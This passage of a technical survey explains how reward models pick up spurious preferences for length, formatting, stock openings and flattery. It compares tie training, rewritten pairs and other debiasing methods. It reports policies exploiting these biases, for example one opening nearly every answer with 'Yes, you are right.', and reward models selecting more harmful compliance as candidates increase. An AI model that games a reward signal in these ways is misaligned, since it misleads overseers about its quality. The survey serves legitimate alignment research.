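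Continued training also raised the average squared margin between equal hotels from 27.4 to 32.8, even though accuracy improved on both tests. Moya and colleagues conclude that the gain in accuracy doesn't show that the model became less sensitive to the spurious details. Part of the increase in margin may reflect scale. The continued model had trained on the strict pairs twice, which tends to widen every margin, and doubling all margins would quadruple the average squared margin without changing any ranking. Comparing the margins on ties with those on strict pairs would show whether the model had come to rely relatively less on the spurious details.

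### Large margins can also mean wrong ties

Selecting ties by margin works in these experiments because every candidate is a true tie by construction, so the model's margin can come only from spurious features. When annotators or an AI judge supply the ties, some of the pairs will be unequal. A good reward model should have a large margin on those pairs, so selecting by margin would pick out the labelling mistakes.

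Suppose a pool of 1,000 pairs treated as ties includes 100 that are really unequal, and the margins have a standard deviation of 1 on the true ties and 3 on the unequal pairs. About 41 of the true ties and 50 of the unequal pairs would have a margin larger than 2 in either direction. If a developer picked these 91 pairs, more than half would be unequal, compared with 10% of the whole pool. Random labels on the unequal pairs would teach the model to ignore real differences in quality.

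Choosing pairs by influence wouldn't reliably prevent this, because influence measures only the effect on spurious features, not any damage to the core weights. Having careful annotators check the selected pairs before training would be safer. This is affordable for a few hundred pairs, although the annotators could have the same bias toward longer responses as the model.

### How much of this is synthetic

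Moya and colleagues generated the features, labels and ties in the linear and network experiments, and used a program to write the hotel descriptions. The emoji task uses real text and safety labels, but the diamonds and their correlation with safety are artificial. Neither paper reports a test of tie training on natural preference data, where length or flattery would be the spurious feature and nobody would know a response's true quality. A commenter on the blog post asked for "a real test of it before drawing conclusions", and the researchers list real data and larger models as future work.

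The closest test on ordinary data is Chen and colleagues' work on translation and summarization, which didn't measure reliance on spurious features. They found that task performance fell with standard DPO but not with versions of DPO that assign ties their own probability.

The experiments also don't test whether tie training reduces reliance on features nobody has identified, which is one of its main expected benefits. In every experiment on the network and the language models, the high-contrast or constructed ties varied the same features whose correlation the researchers later reversed. A direct test would vary length and layout in the ties, for example, and then measure whether the model also relied less on a confident tone.

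## How are equal-quality pairs made, and what do reward models gain from them?

Moya and colleagues could build exact ties because a program wrote their hotel descriptions and they placed the diamonds themselves. Exact ties are harder to make from ordinary answers, because nobody can double a text's length without changing anything else about it. To get around this, research groups either place two existing answers under a question that neither addresses, which makes both equally useless, or have a language model rewrite an answer without changing its quality. Most groups also add new strict pairs at the same time, so an improvement in the reward model isn't enough to show that the ties helped.

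### Answers borrowed from other questions

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) start from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what influences what. In their graph, a preference label can have two causes. One is how well each response meets the needs of the prompt. The other is what they call an artifact, a feature such as length, bold text or a stock opening phrase that depends only on the responses. They want a reward model in which the artifact has no effect on the label. When quality and the artifact are perfectly correlated, ordinary preference data can't show whether the artifact has an effect.

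Changing the prompt breaks the correlation. An answer moved to another question keeps its length and layout but loses its relevance. Suppose the dataset holds the two kettle answers, two answers about baking bread and two about tax returns. Under the kettle question, these six answers form 15 pairs:

- The original kettle pair keeps its label.
- Eight pairs set a kettle answer against a borrowed one, and the kettle answer wins.
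- Six pairs set two borrowed answers against each other. These are the ties, with a target probability of 0.5, which has the same expected loss as a coin flip.

Each original pair therefore yields 14 new ones. Liu and colleagues began with about 700,000 pairs from eight public datasets and trained an ordinary reward model from Gemma-2-9b-it, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. They used it to score a random half of the new pairs and kept only those where its predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2. A tie survived this filter only if the model gave one response at least a 70% chance of being better, which is a margin of at least 0.85. The filter works much like Moya and colleagues' later rule of choosing the ties with the largest margins. About a third of the scored pairs survived, and the team retrained the reward model on a total of 2.4 million pairs.

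Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The largest gain was on Chat Hard, where the differences between answers are subtle, and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%. Accuracy on mathematics and coding fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

### How much the borrowed ties added

Liu and colleagues also trained a version with the borrowed strict pairs but without the ties. They used each reward model to choose training pairs for DPO and tested the resulting policies on AlpacaEval 2 and on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that a language model grades out of 10.

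| Data for the reward model | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 33.5% | 7.27 | 2,416 |
| Original and borrowed strict pairs | 51.7% | 8.44 | 1,722 |
| Original and borrowed strict pairs, and ties | 52.5% | 8.31 | 1,723 |

The borrowed strict pairs account for 18.3 of the 19.0 points gained in win rate and all of the reduction in length. The ties added 0.8 points, which could easily be chance, and the MT-Bench score was slightly higher without them.

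The strict pairs probably did so well because they also counteract a length bonus. Before filtering, a kettle answer is equally likely to be shorter or longer than a borrowed one, so length doesn't help predict the winner. The filter then favours pairs that the first model got wrong, and if that model is length-biased, the irrelevant answer will often be the longer one. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that winners were longer in about 60% of the original pairs but shorter than losers on average in the enlarged dataset. Some of the benefit therefore comes from pairs in which the better response is shorter, and as described earlier, such pairs risk pushing the length weight below zero.

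The weak effect of the ties is harder to explain. In a model that adds up features, a tie between two irrelevant answers reduces the weight on length for all pairs. A neural network can instead lower the loss by learning to recognize that neither answer addresses the question and giving both the same low score, while still preferring the longer of two relevant answers. The model in this experiment reads both responses together and outputs a probability directly, so it only has to output 50% whenever both are off topic.

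Liu and colleagues also tested a feature that their method had no information about. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the winning responses in the training data. They generated up to 64 candidate answers per prompt, added the phrase to some of them at random, and had each reward model pick the best. The model trained on the enlarged data picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. This test comes closer than the hotel experiments to showing that a method can remove a bonus for a feature nobody has named, although it doesn't separate the effect of the ties from that of the borrowed strict pairs.

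### When irrelevant answers are not equal

Some qualities of a response matter under any prompt, but the tie label treats all off-topic responses as equally good. If one borrowed answer is courteous and the other insults the reader, calling them equal teaches the model to ignore insults. Liu and colleagues define an artifact as a property that depends only on the responses, which would include grammar, coherence and abuse as well as length.

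Refusals cause a similar problem. Suppose a prompt asks how to break into a neighbour's house, and the borrowed answers are a bread recipe and "I can't help with that" from another harmful prompt. The rule labels these equal, although the refusal is a good reply. If the original pair contains burglary instructions, the rule even labels them better than the borrowed refusal. Liu and colleagues assume that every response is acceptable for its own prompt because a language model usually wrote it for that prompt. Their data included safety datasets where that assumption is often false. Safety accuracy on RewardBench still rose from 78.5% to 83.9%, so such cases didn't outweigh the benefit.

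The team also offers a proof that training on the enlarged dataset leaves no causal arrow from artifact to label. The proof relies on the labels of the new pairs, which don't depend on artifacts. But the original 700,000 pairs are still in the data, and their labels reflect any preference the annotators had for longer responses. A proof about labels also doesn't establish what a network learns from them.

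### Paraphrases with equal scores

Rewriting keeps both answers relevant, so the network can't learn to score them equally just by detecting that they are off topic. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest kind of rewrite, a paraphrase. For example, it paraphrases the answer "Dolphin and shark" as "Shark and dolphin".

They first built a benchmark by altering the RewardBench pairs in 28 ways that shouldn't change which response is better, such as adding typos, quotation marks or meaningless phrases. All ten leading reward models they tested lost accuracy. In RewardBench's math problems, every correct solution has its result in a LaTeX box, and every wrong one has it under the heading "Answer". Swapping the two formats cut accuracy from above 95% to as low as 73%, so part of the original score came from recognizing the box.

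To make a reward model more stable, Wu and colleagues trained it on HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings of individual responses, with the loss

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2.$$

Here $s$ is the human rating, $\tilde y$ is a paraphrase of $y$ by a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and $\alpha$ is the weight on equality, set to 10 (earlier, $\alpha$ stood for the strict fraction). The second term, a squared penalty, treats a response and its paraphrase as a tie. It has the same shape as the tie loss for small margins, but its gradient keeps growing for large ones, while the tie loss's gradient levels off. A paraphrase that accidentally ruins an answer therefore has more influence on the squared penalty than a faithful one.

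Wu and colleagues compared this model with one that saw the same paraphrases as ordinary training examples, each with the rating of its original. The comparison separates the effect of the equality term from that of having more text. Each cell of the table gives accuracy on the original pairs, then on the altered ones.

| Part of the benchmark | No paraphrases | Paraphrases as extra data | Paraphrases with equality term |
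|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

On altered pairs, the equality term added a modest 0.5 to 3.1 points beyond the gain from the extra data.

Wu and colleagues emphasize that the accuracy gap between original and altered pairs on Chat Hard shrank by about half, from 16.6 to 8.7 points. More than half of that change comes from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original pairs, while accuracy on the altered pairs rose by 3.6 points. They argue that the original scores partly reflect overfitting, and the boxed answers support this. Overfitting doesn't explain the Safety results, where accuracy fell on both versions. The researchers suggest that this happened because HelpSteer2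 has no explicit safety examples.

The model's robustness to paraphrases also improved unevenly. On Chat, the accuracy lost to paraphrasing fell from 5.0 to 1.4 points, but on Chat Hard it hardly changed, from 6.6 to 6.4, even though robustness to the other alterations there improved greatly. This may be because small differences in wording decide many Chat Hard pairs, so a paraphrase can change which answer is better. The equality term may also work partly by discouraging large score differences, whatever the alteration.

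The more stable model also chose better responses. When each reward model picked the best of 64 responses, a judge preferred the new model's choices in up to 59% of comparisons. The judge was the same Llama model that had written the paraphrases, so preferences it shares with the new model may account for some of this result. When the two chosen responses differed in length by at most three tokens, the judge preferred the new model's choice in 57–58% of comparisons, in samples of only 100 to 250.

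Paraphrases like these aren't well suited to removing a length or format bonus. Llama was instructed to paraphrase "while maintaining the style", so most pairs probably differ too little in layout or tone to have much effect on those features.

### Editing the content and matching the rest

Crome, a method from *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), combines borrowed questions with rewriting. For each question, a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) lists five attributes of a good answer. It then edits the responses one attribute at a time, improving the losing response or worsening the winning one. Each edited response forms a new strict pair with its original. In one published example, the prompt requests a table of two causes of global warming, and the version with worsened accuracy says that greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter" instead of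 trapping heat.

An edit to one attribute usually changes others as well. A more complete answer is longer, so the new strict pairs could teach the reward model to like length. The researchers therefore add ties, and they tested three ways of making them:

- **An irrelevant question.** The correct and the spoiled climate tables both appear under an unrelated question, such as the one about the kettle. This requires no further rewriting and covers whatever changed along with the edit.
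- **Matched content.** The language model rewrites the losing response so that its content matches the winner's but its style stays the same. If the short kettle answer had left out the rinsing, the rewrite would add it and keep the single-sentence form.
- **Paraphrases**, with the same instruction that Wu and colleagues used.

The training data came from UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 preference pairs. The researchers generated roughly ten edited pairs for every tie, then applied the same 0.2 filter as Liu and colleagues. They trained with the half-and-half tie loss. Their printed formula has an extra minus sign, so copying it literally would reward large margins on ties. The table gives accuracy for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B-IT that read both responses together. Crome here uses ties with an irrelevant question.

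| Training data | RewardBench | reWordBench | Held-out UltraFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 81.2% | 60.0% | 74.6% |
| RRM's borrowed pairs added | 82.5% | 64.7% | 75.2% |
| Crome's edited pairs and ties added | 87.8% | 72.7% | 74.0% |

Crome's advantage appears only on the two outside benchmarks, which would be expected if it made the reward model rely less on features that still predict the label in UltraFeedback. Because reWordBench wasn't public, Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from its description, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those of Wu and colleagues.

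The ablation supports ties more strongly than the one for RRM. Every version with any kind of tie did better overall than the version with edited strict pairs alone. Ties with an irrelevant question gave the best average on RewardBench, and ties with matched content gave the best on reWordBench. The reWordBench result makes sense because both the benchmark and the matched ties change the form of answers that remain relevant. No version used ties without the edited pairs, so the experiment doesn't show what ties would achieve alone.

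The quality of the rewriting model also matters. With Gemma-3-27B, an open model, in place of Gemini, Crome scored 85.2% on RewardBench and 67.9% on reWordBench. The reWordBench score was 7.9 points higher than with training on the original pairs, compared with a 12.7-point gain when Gemini did the rewriting. Some of the gain with Gemini may therefore come from information about good answers that the reward model learns from Gemini's edits.

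Srivastava and colleagues also tested how having a reward model select among more candidates affects safety. On WildGuardTest, a collection of harmful and harmless requests, they measured how often the selected answer complied with a harmful request. With the ordinary reward model, this rate rose from 32.8% with two candidates to 42.1% with 32. With Crome, it rose less, from 32.2% to 39.4%.

### What the rubric leaves to judgment

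Crome requires a list of core features, though not of spurious ones. Srivastava and colleagues name length and formatting as typical spurious features, yet in the global-warming example the language model included format and conciseness among its five core attributes. That is sensible here, since the user asked for a table, but the edited pairs then train the reward model to prefer tables and short answers, at least for this question. A language model biased toward lists could add format to the rubric for questions where it doesn't matter.

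The edits in the same example also changed attributes they weren't meant to change. The losing response ended with a stray "See Table 1 for additional information", which counts against clarity under the rubric, and the version edited to improve accuracy drops that line. The version of the winning response edited to reduce clarity leaves out the explanation of how greenhouse gases warm the planet, which falls under completeness in the rubric. A language model checked whether each edit changed only its target attribute, and it passed both.

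Srivastava and colleagues analyze edited pairs under the assumption that changing a core attribute never changes a spurious one. They prove that when spurious attributes far outnumber core ones, the error in the learned weights depends mainly on the number of core attributes and only weakly on the number of spurious ones. Real edits violate the assumption because they also change length and style, so the researchers add ties under irrelevant questions.

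The matched ties have their own weakness, because the rewriter is instructed to keep the losing response's original meaning and also adopt the winning response's content. It can't fully do both if the losing response is wrong. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the content doesn't match perfectly and leave improvements to future work.

### Same content at another length

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, build equal-quality pairs but don't train on them as ties. They sort responses into five length classes and have GPT-4o-mini rewrite them. Some rewrites change the length but keep the content, for instance by adding or removing filler. Others make the content worse at the same length, for instance by removing details or substituting false ones.

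A reference reward model might prefer the long list to the short answer in the kettle example. GPT-4o-mini then shortens the list to the length of the other answer, and the shortened list should be as good as the original. If the reference model prefers the short answer to the shortened list, Kim and colleagues conclude that it had preferred the original list because of its length. They call a pair length-biased if more than half of such comparisons reverse the ranking. Of 49,861 pairs, all chosen because the preferred response was longer, 47.4% were length-biased by this definition.

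The team then builds new strict pairs from the length-biased ones. The original short answer beats the shortened list, and each answer beats a version of itself with worse content. The only tie is between the list and its shortened version, and it never enters the training data. The equal-quality pairs therefore help to find and relabel doubtful comparisons, but the training uses about 412,000 strict pairs whose answers are roughly equal in length.

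This relabelling relies heavily on the reference model. A flip shows only that the ranking changed when the length did; the short answer may not be better. If the shortened list lost a useful step, or if the reference model judges content badly, the new label is wrong. A classifier checked whether the rewrites kept the content, but it rejected well under 1% of them, so either nearly all the rewrites kept the content or the check was lenient.

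The main test used pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people preferred a much shorter response. The original reward model, with 3 billion parameters, agreed with people on 24.9% of these pairs, and after full retraining it agreed on 49.3%. Always choosing the shorter response would give 100%, and guessing would give about 50%. The retrained model no longer favours length, but it is no better than guessing at recognizing the better answer in these pairs. Its average score on the first version of RewardBench was also close to guessing, at 50.6%, compared with 48.6% before retraining.

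Retraining with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, left the Chatbot Arena figure at 24.8%. This may be because, under the linear theory, pairs of equal length can't directly reduce an existing length bonus. Full retraining may have succeeded by overwriting most of what the old model had learned. Kim and colleagues instead point to the limits of partial retraining.

The results for the policies look better than those for the reward models. A policy trained with the new reward model wrote answers about half as long on average as one trained with the old one (1,118 versus 2,048). Its length-controlled win rate against a Llama 2 model rose from 19.0% to 37.2%, and its ordinary win rate from 28.5% to 32.6%. The conference paper reports no run with only one of the two kinds of new pair, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the relabelled verdicts and how much from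 the pairs with worsened content.

### What else changes in a rewrite

All these rewriting methods assume that a language model can change one property of a text without changing others. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) tested this with film reviews. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then told GPT-4o to make each review begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, although it had not been told to. In one example, the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Anyone who compared only these two texts would conclude that the reward model gives lower rewards to reviews that begin with a vowel.

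The researchers solve this by rewriting the text a second time so that it opens with a vowel again. The second rewrite also scored −5.6. Neither rewrite has typos, so comparing them correctly shows that the opening letter has no effect. As the researchers added more typos across the whole set of reviews, the estimate from one rewrite moved further from zero, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero.

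Reber and colleagues used the method to measure reward models rather than train them. In several leading models, the effect of length on the score was much smaller than it appeared in a simple comparison of long and short answers.

A developer could make ties the same way, by pairing the two rewrites with each other instead of pairing the original with its rewrite. Because both responses would have the language model's polish, the tie would mainly train the reward model not to reward the intended feature. It would not train the model to stop rewarding the polish itself. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost the researchers about $60.

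The proof that two rewrites give a correct average assumes that the side effects are the same in both directions and add to the score independently of everything else. Correcting typos meets the first condition, but changing length often won't. A model that lengthens the kettle answer may add an explanation that vinegar dissolves limescale, and a model that shortens it may remove that explanation. The longer rewrite contains more information than the shorter one, and a second rewrite doesn't cancel that difference. Even when both conditions hold, only the average is guaranteed to be correct, and any single pair may be unequal.

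None of the teams that trained on rewrites had people compare them on a large scale. Wu and colleagues made small manual checks, Srivastava and colleagues relied on a language model, and Kim and colleagues relied on their classifier. In the controlled pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, people mostly rejected the versions that GPT-4o had lengthened or filled with jargon, which gives some idea of what larger human checks might have found. A developer who treated those pairs as ties would have been wrong about many, at least by the standard of human preference.

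A few hundred human judgments would be enough to detect a mismatch of that size. With 400 pairs, the share of wins for the longer version has a margin of error of about five points. A result near 50% would be weaker evidence of equality, because the extra length could clearly help in some pairs and clearly hurt in others.

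## How else can a reward model be made to ignore a feature?

Training on ties requires pairs of responses that someone has good reason to call equal. Other methods keep the existing preference pairs and change the training objective, the network, the weight of each pair or the finished scores. Most of these require a way to measure the feature instead of equal pairs. Many also try to remove the correlation between score and length, whereas ties are meant to make the score invariant to length. A score can have zero correlation with length and still depend on it.

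### Zero correlation and invariance

Suppose a dataset holds four long and four short answers, with a quality of 3 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. Three of the long answers are correct, but only one of the short ones is. An ideal reward equals quality and ignores length, yet its correlation with length is 0.5, because good answers really are longer here. The long answers average 2.5 and the short ones 1.5. Subtracting each group's average removes the correlation:

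| Answer | Number of answers | Ideal reward | Reward with zero correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Long, wrong | 1 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Short, correct | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Short, wrong | 3 | 1 | −0.5 |

The new reward penalizes length. A short correct answer scores one point more than an equally correct long one, and a long answer of quality 3.5 would score lower than a short one of quality 3.

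The opposite error is also possible. If three of the short answers but only one of the long ones were correct, a reward that added a point for length would average 2.5 in both groups. Its correlation with length would be zero, even though padding any answer would still add a point.

RM-Bench, a benchmark with 1,327 prompts, comes closer to measuring invariance. As *Patterning in Practice* describes it, each correct or incorrect response exists in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. In the Easy pairs the correct response has the richer style, in the Hard pairs the incorrect one does, and in the Normal pairs the styles match. A reward model that ignored style would be about equally accurate on all three kinds of pair. The test isn't perfect, because a language model wrote the plainer versions and a concise version can lose useful detail.

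### Matching the scores across lengths

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from a formal definition of invariance by Veitch and colleagues (2021). Let $Z$ be a feature such as length, and let $T(z)$ be the prompt and response that we would have seen if the feature had had the value $z$. A reward is *counterfactually invariant* if

$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

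This requirement can be stricter than holding everything but length fixed. If a longer answer would also have included another useful step, the reward has to ignore that step too.

Checking the definition directly would require the same response at different lengths, which Wang and colleagues consider very hard to produce. They use a weaker condition instead, that the score be statistically independent of length. They sort responses into bins by length and add a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

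$$-\log\sigma\big(r(\text{winner}) - r(\text{loser})\big) + \lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'}).$$

Here $P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are, including differences in spread and shape as well as in the average. The developer has to name the feature and group responses by it, but the feature doesn't need to be numerical. In one experiment the bins were 60 demographic groups.

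Wang and colleagues describe independence as a necessary but not sufficient condition for invariance. It is necessary only if their causal diagram is right, and in that diagram the part of a response that length doesn't affect is unrelated to length. In the example with eight answers, the ideal reward is invariant to length but not independent of it, so the penalty would push the model away from that reward.

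A second version of the penalty avoids part of this problem by comparing bins separately among winners and among losers. If the correct answers in the example are the winners, the ideal reward gives every winner a 3 and every loser a 1, whatever their length, and the penalty is zero. The penalty would still be above zero if quality varied among the winners and the longer winners were better.

This difference probably explains the results of their sycophancy experiment. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the winner in 80% of pairs and to the loser in the other 20%. Any accurate reward then correlates with the phrase, so a penalty over all responses conflicts with accuracy. After reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, the policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled responses on 92.7% of test prompts. The penalty over all responses reduced this to 62.6%, and the separate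 penalties reduced it to 19.8%. The user's suggested answer in the prompt template is correct, so the phrase is true, and the experiment measures reliance on a stock opening more than flattery.

The separate penalties don't always work better. In a test on film reviews with an artificial link between topic and sentiment, policies trained with the separate penalties classified 55–69% of reviews correctly, compared with 70–78% for policies trained with the ordinary reward model and 85–90% for those trained with the penalty over all responses.

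### Hiding the feature from the score

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, use *mutual information*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It is zero only if the two are independent, so it also detects relationships that a linear correlation misses, such as a score that peaks at medium length. Their method, DIR, aims to maximize

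$$I(\text{predicted preference};\ \text{prompt and responses}) - \lambda\, I(\text{predicted preference};\ b),$$

where $b$ records whether the winner is longer than the loser. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss takes care of the first term.

For the second term, the researchers train a small classifier $q$ to guess $b$ from $\Delta h$, the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two responses. Over a batch of $B$ pairs, the penalty is

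$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_i\Big[\log q(b_i \mid \Delta h_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_j \log q(b_j \mid \Delta h_i)\Big].$$

The bracket compares how well the classifier predicts a pair's own label with how well it predicts labels from the whole batch. If the representations reveal which response is longer, the first part is larger and the penalty is positive. If they reveal nothing, the penalty is zero. The classifier and the reward model take turns updating, so the reward model has to keep hiding the feature from a classifier that keeps adapting. (The published loss has the opposite sign, which would reward the model for revealing the feature.)

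The developer needs to label each pair for each feature, for example "the winner is longer", but doesn't need to measure the feature exactly. The ideal reward in the example also satisfies this condition, because $b$ and $\Delta h$ both compare the winner with the loser. A correct answer beats a wrong one by two points whichever is longer, so $b$ can't be inferred from the margin.

Li and colleagues trained on the Skywork preference data, where winners are shorter than losers on average (623 tokens against 707, including the prompt). An ordinary reward model's scores still correlated with length on RM-Bench, at 0.533. DIR reduced the correlation only to 0.468, the lowest of the methods they compared. Some of the remaining correlation may be legitimate, because the longer versions in RM-Bench often contain more information.

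The results on formatting are much stronger and measure invariance directly. Following Zhang and colleagues' protocol, the team added a few pairs that wrongly rewarded bold text and lists. The ordinary reward model then favoured bold text in 89.0% of test pairs and lists in 92.5%, and DIR reduced these figures to 51.2% and 52.0%. In these pairs, a label for bold text marks one specific change, whereas a label for length also correlates with everything else that makes an answer longer.

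DIR can handle several features by adding a classifier for each, but the penalties can interfere with one another. In one test, losing responses began with a flattering phrase. Accuracy rose from 82.6% to 88.6% when DIR targeted only the phrase, but only to 84.4% when it also targeted length.

Policies trained with the length-debiased reward model wrote shorter answers and did better on benchmarks. One such policy, starting from Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 66.2% over nine tasks, compared with 63.3% for a policy trained with a public Skywork reward model. The extra classifier raised the reward model's training time from 50 to 67 minutes.

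### Penalizing correlation with several features at once

PRISM, a method from Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, also targets several features together. Its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(m - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2\sum_j \mathrm{corr}(r, \Phi_j)^2,$$

where $m$ is the margin and $\Phi_j$ is a measurement of spurious feature $j$. The last term penalizes any linear correlation between score and feature within a batch, so it has the weakness shown in the example.

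The term $K$ measures how similar the two responses are in their spurious features. It is 1 if they match on all of them and approaches 0 as they differ more. Subtracting $K$ requires a wider margin on matched pairs, which gives those pairs more influence on training. This makes sense because spurious features can't explain the label when they are equal. But the effect is small. Ye and colleagues never set $\lambda_1$ above 0.1, and at that value the gradient from a matched pair with a margin of 1 is scaled by 0.29 instead of 0.27. $K$ is also the same whether the winner or the loser is longer, so it doesn't show the direction of a bias.

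PRISM requires a number for every feature. A program counted characters and measured vocabulary variety, and GPT-4o rated sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness from 0 to 10. Helpfulness is a strange choice, because a reward model is supposed to track it.

On RM-Bench, PRISM's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. Yet the model was right on 90.6% of Easy pairs and only 46.9% of Hard ones, so it still relied heavily on style. One possible explanation for this mismatch is that the researchers didn't measure formatting, which also differs between the two splits. Another is that the correlation pools responses to different prompts. The Bradley-Terry loss compares only responses to the same prompt, so scores can be higher overall for some prompts than for others. If short refusals of harmful requests score high and long programs score low, the overall correlation can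 be zero even though the model prefers the longer of two answers to every prompt.

### A separate output for length

ODIN, from 2024, was an earlier attempt to build the separation into the network. Wang and colleagues describe it as a reward model with two linear output layers, one of which isolates the quality of the content. Only that layer's output goes into reinforcement learning. The method requires the developer to know the length of each response.

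ODIN's training also penalizes linear correlation between the quality output and length, according to Li and colleagues, with the aim of removing it. If better answers are longer, the part of quality that rises with length has to go into the other output, which the developer discards. In the example with eight answers, the quality output would be the last column of the table, where long answers lose one point.

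### Reweighting the preference pairs

The method in *Patterning in Practice* changes how much each existing pair counts in training. It begins with a finished reward model, from which the researchers sample 400 slightly different versions of its weights. For each training pair they check whether the versions that fit the pair better also do better on the Easy, Normal and Hard splits of RM-Bench. The *susceptibility* of a split to pair $j$ is

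$$\chi_j = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\text{loss on the split},\ \text{loss on pair } j - \text{average training loss}\big).$$

A negative value means that giving the pair more weight should lower the loss on that split.

The researchers then choose a target, such as a higher loss on Easy pairs and a lower one on Hard pairs. With $\chi$ as the table of susceptibilities for every split and pair, $\chi^{\dagger}$ as its pseudo-inverse and $d\mu$ as the target, the weight of pair $j$ is

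$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^{\dagger} d\mu)_j.$$

Here the constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change and is not the strict fraction from earlier. About 5% of the weights were negative, and the researchers swapped the winner and loser in those pairs. They then retrained Gemma 2 9B on the reweighted data.

Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard pairs and fell by 14.0 on Easy pairs. On chat prompts, it fell from 90.5% to 65.5% on Easy pairs and rose from 29.9% to 65.9% on Hard pairs, leaving the two nearly equal. On code, accuracy barely changed, and the gap between Easy and Hard pairs remained above 40 points.

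The largest side effect was on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The right response is a full answer and the wrong one is a short refusal, so the longer response is better. Accuracy on Easy pairs of this kind fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced much of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer beat a much shorter refusal. Patterning had given these pairs an average weight of only 0.27. Resetting their weights to 1 reduced the loss from 44.1 to 13.3 points without hurting accuracy on Hard pairs. A more detailed target, with a separate goal for each type of prompt, nearly avoided the problem but improved accuracy on Hard pairs less, by 10.2 points.

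A developer could instead skip the susceptibilities and give less weight to pairs with a longer winner. The researchers tried this in a single run, with weights that depended only on the difference in word count. Accuracy on Easy pairs fell from 87.6% to 46.3%, while accuracy on Hard pairs rose from 42.0% to 72.0%, so the new model preferred the plainer style. On RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, accuracy fell by 9.4 points, compared with 1.5 for patterning in a matching run. The comparison puts the simpler method at a disadvantage, because its adjustment for length was about 19 times as steep as the average trend in patterning's weights. The researchers acknowledge that a gentler adjustment might work better.

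Patterning requires a benchmark whose pairs vary the unwanted feature, but it doesn't require measuring length in the training data. Here, the same benchmark was also the main test. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, although a developer can reuse the weights. The weights raised accuracy on Hard pairs by 16.0 points for a smaller Gemma 2 model and 13.6 for a larger one, but by only 2.8 for a Llama model.

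A benchmark like RM-Bench could also supply ties directly, since it contains every response in three styles. Pairing the styles of each response would give nearly 8,000 ties. A developer would have to discard those in which the concise version had lost something useful, and would need a different benchmark for testing. *Patterning in Practice* discusses tie training as a related method but doesn't test it.

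### Correcting the scores afterwards

The cheapest approach leaves the reward model as it is and adjusts its scores. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that a score is the sum of true quality and a bonus that depends only on length. They estimate the bonus as the average score of responses of similar length, then subtract it:

$$r_{\text{new}}(x) = r(x) - \text{average score at the length of } x.$$

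Their main version replaces the simple average with a locally weighted regression, which fits a smooth curve by giving the most weight to responses of similar length. This version needs a way to measure the feature and a batch of scored responses, but no preference labels. Calibrating 300,000 responses took 30 seconds on one processor.

This is the same operation as in the example with eight answers, and it's right only if true quality doesn't depend on length. Huang and colleagues state this assumption. For cases where it fails, they provide a constant that lets the developer subtract only part of the estimated bonus, but the developer then has to decide how much of the bonus is legitimate.

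Across 33 reward models on RewardBench, calibration reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.293 to 0.023 and raised accuracy by 3.1 points. A simple penalty of 0.001 per character raised it by 2.2 points. When the researchers used the scores to label training data for Llama 3 8B, the length-controlled win rate was 41.8% with the original scores, 50.0% with the simple penalty and 51.4% with calibration. The simple penalty thus provided most of the benefit, but its effect depends on the scale of a reward model's scores, and it had no effect on some models.

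### Editing the network while it scores

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) adjust the reward model's internal activity instead. They measure length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and overlap with the prompt in 500 RewardBench examples. They find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with each feature, and fix those neurons at their median values whenever the model scores a response. The edits affect fewer than 2% of the neurons, mostly in the early layers.

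Holding those neurons constant may not stop length from affecting the score, because other neurons may contain the same information. It could also make the model worse at judging content, since a neuron that tracks length may contribute to that too. A strong correlation shows that a neuron's activity varies with length, but not that the neuron raises the score of longer answers.

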